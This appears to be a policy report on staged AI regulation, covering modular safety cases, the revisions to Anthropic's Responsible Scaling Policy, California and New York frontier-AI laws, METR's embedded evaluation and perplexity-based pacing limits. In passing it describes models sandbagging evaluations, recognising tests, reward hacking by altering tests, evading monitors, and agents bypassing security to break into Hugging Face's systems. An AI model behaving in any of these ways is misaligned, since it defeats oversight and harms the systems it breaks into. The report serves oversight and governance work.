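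The delay will also have lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. New units of the same model are exempt too, so a company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

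On this evidence, the delay was mainly a retreat, but the Act's modular structure limited it to the high-risk duties. If the rules for general-purpose models had depended on the same unfinished standards, legislators would probably have had to postpone them too.

### Where modules fail

Some risks involve several modules at once. Suppose Larkspur gives novices no useful help with biology but is good at breaking into networks. It passes the biology test, yet a criminal could use it to steal a dangerous protocol from a laboratory. Neither module covers this risk, because the biology module tests only what Larkspur knows and the cyber module tests only what it can break into, not what someone could learn by breaking in.

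Automated AI research can speed up progress towards every other dangerous ability, so ARI gives it special treatment. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, including how much compute they devoted to autonomous work and what share of the results people checked. They would have four business days to report a major change. The regulator could use these reports to tell when the cyber and biology standards were likely to need early revision.

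Gaps can also open when legislators move a subject from one law to another. The Omnibus takes machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and leaves it to the EU's machinery law. To avoid a gap, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If these requirements are late, as the technical standards were, AI-controlled machinery could lack the protection that other high-risk products have.

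A change to one module can also weaken another that nobody has changed. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice. But if legislators later weakened the Cyber Resilience Act, they would also weaken the AI Act, perhaps without noticing.

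The effect can be large. Suppose Calder's biology module relies on a filter, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a malicious user gets past it. The security module allows a 5 per cent chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a thief could run Larkspur without the filter. If the two events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6 per cent. If the regulator then relaxes the security module to allow a 10 per cent chance of theft, the total rises to about 11 per cent, even though the estimate in the biology module is still 1 per cent.

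### Writing the dependencies down

Safety engineers deal with this problem by dividing a safety case into modules, each with its own argument and evidence. Each module also has an interface, which lists the claims the module supports, the assumptions it makes and the claims it relies on from other modules. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, a claim that one module takes from another is called an *away goal*. A *contract* records which module relies on which claim. An engineer can then change a module freely as long as its claims still hold. If one no longer holds, the contracts show which other arguments need review.

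Part of Larkspur's safety case might look like this:

| Module | Claim | What it borrows or assumes | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | The filter keeps hazardous help from the public | Thieves are unlikely to get the weights (from security) | Weaker protection against theft |
| Security | The chance of theft is at most 5 per cent a year | Larkspur cannot break into a network like Calder's (from cyber) | A higher score on the cyber test |
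| Cyber | Larkspur cannot break into well-defended networks | The testers brought out its full ability | Evidence that it underperformed on purpose |

When Larkspur's cyber score rose from 11 networks to 23, the invented statute left Calder's biology duties unchanged. The table shows why that may have been a mistake. An attacker might now use Larkspur to break into Calder and steal the weights, which casts doubt on the security claim. The biology claim depends on the security claim, so Calder would have to check both before relying on the filter.

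Contracts can also reveal circular arguments. For example, the cyber module's claim that Larkspur is harmless might depend on Calder's network containing it, while the security module's claim that the network is safe might depend on Larkspur being unable to break into it.

A contract can only record dependencies that somebody has noticed. To find others, a regulator could give one team of testers the whole system and a goal that isn't tied to any module, such as getting hazardous biological help by any route. The team might try to trick the filter, copy the weights in a simulated break-in, or use Larkspur to steal from a mock laboratory. If the team succeeded by a route missing from the safety case, Calder would have to add the dependency and reopen every module that relied on it.

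## Company frameworks, the laws built on them, and who enforces them

AI companies wrote the first staged rules for frontier models themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published promise that if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability (a capability threshold), the company will have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within the next eight months. California, New York and Illinois have since based laws on such frameworks.

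In the invented regime, a regulator wrote the cyber module and decided whether Larkspur could pass each gate. Under a company framework, the developer does both, unless a law or an outside assessor takes over part of the work.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

The early RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Until May 2025, all Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that month puts a preliminary assessment first, followed by a comprehensive one, a decision about the model's capabilities, and then the safeguards.

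In an October 2024 entry in its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the protections it was planning. Four layers would guard against misuse. Access controls would vary the safeguards by type of customer. Classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time. A slower system would look for anything the classifiers missed, with a small model scanning the traffic and a stronger one examining whatever looked suspicious. Finally, staff would patch newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access, grant access only temporarily, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

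Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold. Opus 4 did well enough on biology tests that Anthropic could no longer do so, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2. One of the new security controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to copy and give the security team a better chance of noticing a theft.

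Anthropic accepted the burden of the safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, which is how a threshold should work when tests are uncertain. METR's template also makes this the default.

Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. ASL-3 security had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. Version 2.2 of the RSP, dated 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is plausible, but a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the developer can change its requirements a week before it applies.

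### How the companies rewrote their promises

The October 2024 revision followed a year in which Anthropic missed some of its own requirements. One round of evaluations finished three days past its three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. In one domain, staff did not design the tests to establish the promised safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could calculate it with confidence. Both reasons were sound in 2024, but at the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons more than triple in six months.

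The February 2026 rewrite was far larger. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

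Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can. It may also pause in other cases, but it has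 not promised to.

| RSP version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations; Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough from each threshold | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Fewer types of insider covered by ASL-3 security | Looser |
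| 3.0, February 2026 | Industry-wide safeguards become recommendations; new public Risk Reports and safety roadmaps | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company may demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

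Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the trust must both approve it. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

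The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured as a safety case with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough threats. The chapter also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The roadmaps set goals with deadlines, which Anthropic calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set this goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and completed it on 6 October. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic judged the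 result itself, and missing the deadline would not have stopped it from releasing a model.

OpenAI made a similar concession to competition earlier, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The revision removed persuasion from the list of abilities that could trigger safeguards.

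By contrast, Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews, which the company already carried out before public releases, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The extension closed part of the gap that Kwon and Casper describe, where a rule takes effect only when a product reaches the public.

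The companies now publish more about their reasoning and cover more kinds of danger than they did in 2023. But Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened their promises to stop if safeguards are inadequate, by making them depend partly on what other developers do. That is a good argument for a law that binds all developers, and Anthropic makes it. The RSP says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant developer and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

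### From company policy to state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a promise in the framework, but the developer still chooses the thresholds and can rewrite them.

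A developer can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and says it covers SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework. Breaching the RSP would therefore not automatically break California law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach behind the statute. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. Singer and colleagues defend this approach as a way to produce evidence for better rules later, and say SB 53 should not be the final step.

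Most of the duties in SB 53 only require disclosure. A large developer must produce a report when it releases a frontier model, and must send the California Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It can go ahead with the release or the internal use whatever these documents contain, and no official can use SB 53 to hold back a release. The only staged duties are those the company wrote into its own framework.

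SB 53's incident rules also have a gap. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to bypass security controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether the attack met the reporting threshold, and that companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about such incidents.

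The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act requires faster incident reports than SB 53, within 72 hours, and gives oversight to an office in New York's financial regulator. The duties begin in January 2027.

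Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that Singer and colleagues also count among the frameworks SB 53 inspired. Like California and New York, Illinois has made publishing safety plans a legal duty. None of the three states requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model, so the company still decides whether to release it.

### Company staff, paid auditors and embedded evaluators

Company staff do most of the checking. They know the models best and have full access to them, but their employer benefits from a favourable result. Under the RSP, Anthropic's experts write the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. At least 200 employees must receive the full report. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns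 in public. These protections matter because an employee may be the only person able to tell that a published report is misleading.

A company can also hire an auditor. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the board, but would not judge whether its conclusions were right. Hired auditors also have a reason to please the company, since they may want to be hired again. The RSP tries to limit this problem for people who review Risk Reports by ruling out financial interests in Anthropic and close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but a firm that earns half its income from them would still be acceptable under that wording.

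An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR and named the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as other evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

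Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR has similar access, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has given up any right to block publication but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

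Access is also of limited use without skilled people, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement. She added that evaluators need tests that others can repeat. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, which would require many more evaluators than now exist.

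The field is small, and people change employers within it. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, to OpenAI. These moves spread expertise, but they also mean that someone assessing a company may be thinking about working there later.

Government bodies have the authority that the other assessors lack, but they do not yet have enough staff. The EU's evaluation unit, for example, has only 36 people. In the Fable 5 case, one American agency tested the safeguards, but export controls provided the power to keep the model off the market.

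### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR had already shown the value of an outside reader when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Much of that evidence came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed partly because of its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected the conclusion without them.

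The autumn 2026 assessment went deeper. METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about half a person-year of work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews there and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the project.

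METR used this access to measure models the public had never seen. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR learned the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which made the acceleration much clearer. But METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

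The findings bear on a threshold in the RSP. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if the rate of progress has doubled, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

In the policy's example of doubling, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so the doubled rate is 9^2, or 81-fold. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which in the policy's example would be 9^1.9, or about 65-fold. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, equivalent to 27-fold to about 470-fold in the example, so the data are consistent with growth below or above the doubling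 threshold. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Whether progress will keep speeding up depends on whether something else, such as a shortage of chips, becomes a bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can therefore examine METR's case on the size of the speed-up, but not on the part of the test about whether it will continue.

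METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic described what it removed as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is legitimate, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger the assessment covered. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR made that easier by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

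Redaction of Anthropic's August report hid how close the company was to a number that matters in its own policy, a twofold speedup of research by AI. The public version said, defensibly, that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but also that the company plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

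METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Under the RSP, Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

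The company had revised this threshold on 8 July so that it would not count as crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate flat. METR estimated the overall rate, so the new exception would not apply.

Two weeks after METR's report, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In his essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are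 "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic chose to pause, although no American law written for AI required it to.

### Bills that would add enforcement

Proposals to change this differ mainly in when an official could step in.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies have signed; voluntary | Pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators |
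| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Circulated in Congress in October | Government could block a model to prevent imminent large-scale harm |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced | Federal framework; three-year suspension of state rules on model development |
| AB 1 (California) | Introduced on 7 December | Risk assessments, state-assigned evaluators and emergency orders |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is the least demanding. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic presented its arrangement with METR alongside this pledge. A company that chose a friendly auditor and gave it little access could still say it had kept the pledge.

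Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, but only to prevent imminent harm involving more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill's standard for blocking a model is too narrow, because it would be very hard to meet before release. David Sacks made the opposite objection to the bill's compute threshold, saying it would cover too many companies.

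Suppose officials believed there was a 5 per cent chance that a new model would help someone kill 10,000 people within two years. The expected toll would be 500 deaths, ten times the figure in the draft, yet they could hardly call the harm imminent. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but its bill would require the government to show that a disaster was close. This high standard protects companies from arbitrary orders and suits an emergency power. For approval before release, however, it puts the burden of proof on the government, which has less information than the company.

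The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would set up a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by early December, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

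California's AB 1 would go furthest in turning SB 53 into a staged regime. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, the same day as SB 27, a separate bill to limit the pace of development. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, so it could cover many of the 2026 Claude models that SB 53's definition leaves out. Its strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whether or not they have revenue.

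Developers would have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use and again before release. In this report's terms, these are the weaker kind of gate, because the developer must produce evidence but does the assessment itself. The state would also assign embedded evaluators to the large developers. This would remove the weakest point in Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which is that Anthropic chooses its assessor and could end the relationship. The evaluators' usefulness would still depend heavily on redactions. An evaluator who could pass confidential evidence to officials would be far more useful than one who could only publish a summary, because officials could act on evidence the public may not see.

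AB 1 would also require developers to report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. This power would have suited the attack on Hugging Face, but it would apply only after something had gone wrong, so an official could not use it to refuse a release because a risk assessment was poor.

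Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, provided that legislators fix some technical problems. He reports that California's attorney general is a formal co-sponsor. The bill still has to pass both houses and get the governor's signature, and even then Congress could override parts of it. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development.

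## Limits on the pace of development tied to safety milestones

A company can pause its releases, as Anthropic did in November 2026, and still train stronger models or use them internally. Other proposals from the same weeks would slow development itself so that safety work can keep up, an approach people in the field call *pacing*. In the version closest to staged regulation, the industry or a regulator caps capability, and developers may exceed the cap only after researchers reach a stated safety milestone.

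A pacing limit differs from a gate on a single model. Suppose Calder wants to train a successor to Larkspur. At an ordinary gate, Calder can go ahead if it shows that the new model is safe enough. Under a pacing limit, even strong evidence about the new model would not let Calder train above the agreed level until someone had reached a safety milestone, such as building a monitor that catches sabotage by models that hide their reasoning. Because every developer would have to stop at the same level, a careful company would not fall behind by stopping. Anthropic did not have that assurance when it weakened its own promises in February.

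### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a limit of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argues that the intelligence of modern models comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, so companies should compare models by how well they predict, using a measure called perplexity. He published OpenAI's own scores as a first step, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

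*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and on what they must achieve before going beyond it. Further limits would follow. Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at recognising tests. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models, and to have testers attack the safety cases for those models by the time anyone first uses the models.

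Pachocki writes of "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, which doesn't specify who has to reach the milestone. If one company's success raised the limit for everyone, a competitor without the new monitor could also train the stronger models. If each company had to reach the milestone itself, the first to do so would gain a lead, which would reward safety research but bring back some of the race between companies. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company waits for its own ability to improve.

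### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

Lower log-perplexity, also called the model's loss, is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

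overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. The right-hand column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

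The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, an improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 adds up to 150, so the better model assigns the whole text a probability *e*^150, or about 10^65, times higher.

OpenAI's scores have recently improved much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the published data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months, compared with 2.7 years at the older rate. If the industry wants a limit at 0.70, it may have only a few months to agree on one.

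Loss has advantages as a basis for a limit. A developer can measure it at every checkpoint and stop training when the model reaches the limit, without recruiting volunteers or building simulated networks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A loss limit also remains useful despite the efficiency gains that weaken compute thresholds, because a more efficient training run reaches the same limit with less computation.

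### Comparing different tokenizers

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and each company designs its own. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each Anthropic token is therefore a smaller piece of text and easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would look closer to a fixed limit than an equally good OpenAI model.

Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 240. One tokenizer divides the file into 300 tokens and the other into 400. The first model's log-perplexity is 240 / 300 = 0.80, and the second's is 240 / 400 = 0.60. If companies had to stop when log-perplexity fell below 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue.

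Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference:

loss per byte = log-perplexity × (tokens / bytes)

This gives 0.80 × 300 / 1,200 = 0.20 for the first model and 0.60 × 400 / 1,200 = 0.20 for the second. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to 0.29 bits per byte. Several OpenAI researchers replied to Davidmanheim that the adjustment is easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, but OpenAI's own chart may have the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

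Loss per byte still depends on the text used. OpenAI measures it on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code, so Kaplan says the two scales are not comparable. A fair limit would need one test text that no company had trained on. An outside evaluator could keep the text secret and run each model on it. Otherwise a company could train on the text, or on something very similar, which would make its score meaningless.

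### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures. His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, so a limit based on it would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage lists his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

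| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the company's progress in that time.

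Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains. Suppose Calder has a model with a loss of 0.76. It adds a nonsense token that never appears in real text and has the model always give that token a probability of 10 per cent. Every other probability falls to nine tenths of what it was, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9 = 0.105, to 0.865. Calder's engineers can remove the token whenever they use the model, without making it perform worse. An auditor with access to the model would catch this trick, but a gradual change to the training data would be harder to identify as cheating. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate cheating would be easy, but thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

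Third, Kaplan worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage. If one is flawed, such as a coding task that the model can pass by altering the tests, the developer may accidentally reward cheating. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

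How much a loss limit would slow progress depends on how fast models improve without better pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrected for their different tokenizers. At a fixed loss, their scores on a public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same ratio held at the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure the ratio would hold, because companies under a limit would have much more reason to improve the later stages of training.

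Kaplan would therefore track other measures alongside loss, including a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover what loss misses, but they share the problems of capability tests, including the difficulty of eliciting a model's full abilities and models that recognise when they are being tested. A limit that applied once any one measure reached its threshold would be harder to evade than a limit on loss alone.

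### SB 27 and the research loop

California's SB 27 would mainly limit how companies use computers and models in research, whereas Pachocki would limit what models can do. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors that could then build even better ones. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest but did not name them.

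From 1 April 2027, each of these developers could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier AI research. Lifland and colleagues explain that this research would include training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet give the percentage.

Suppose Calder has 100,000 chips and uses 70,000 of them for research. A cap of 50 per cent would force it to move 20,000 to other work, such as serving customers or safety. But if Calder later doubled its total to 200,000 chips, it could use 100,000 for research, more than before the cap. A percentage cap therefore sets a fixed limit on research only while a company's total compute stays the same. It also favours companies with many customers, because they can use the other half of their chips profitably. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has doubts about percentage caps but supports other parts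 of the bill.

SB 27 would also impose a waiting period on each new model, starting when the developer last changed the model's weights. During this period, the developer could only train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to how it designs and trains AI. The bill leaves the length of the period open too. If the period were three months and Calder finished a model on 1 June, its researchers could start using the model to automate frontier research on 1 September. If Calder retrained the model on 15 August, it would have to wait until 15 November to use the retrained version this way.

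The waiting period would slow the feedback from one generation of models to the next. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month wait would leave researchers using models whose horizons are about 44 per cent shorter than those of the newest ones (1 − 2^(−3/3.6)). Customers could use the newest model during the wait, so the company could still earn money from it.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027 it could also restrict the rate of progress in other ways, or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Officials might be able to use these powers to create a limit like Pachocki's,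 by tying the next increase to a stated test of the companies' monitors. Without such a test, a developer would have little idea what safety work would get it a higher limit.

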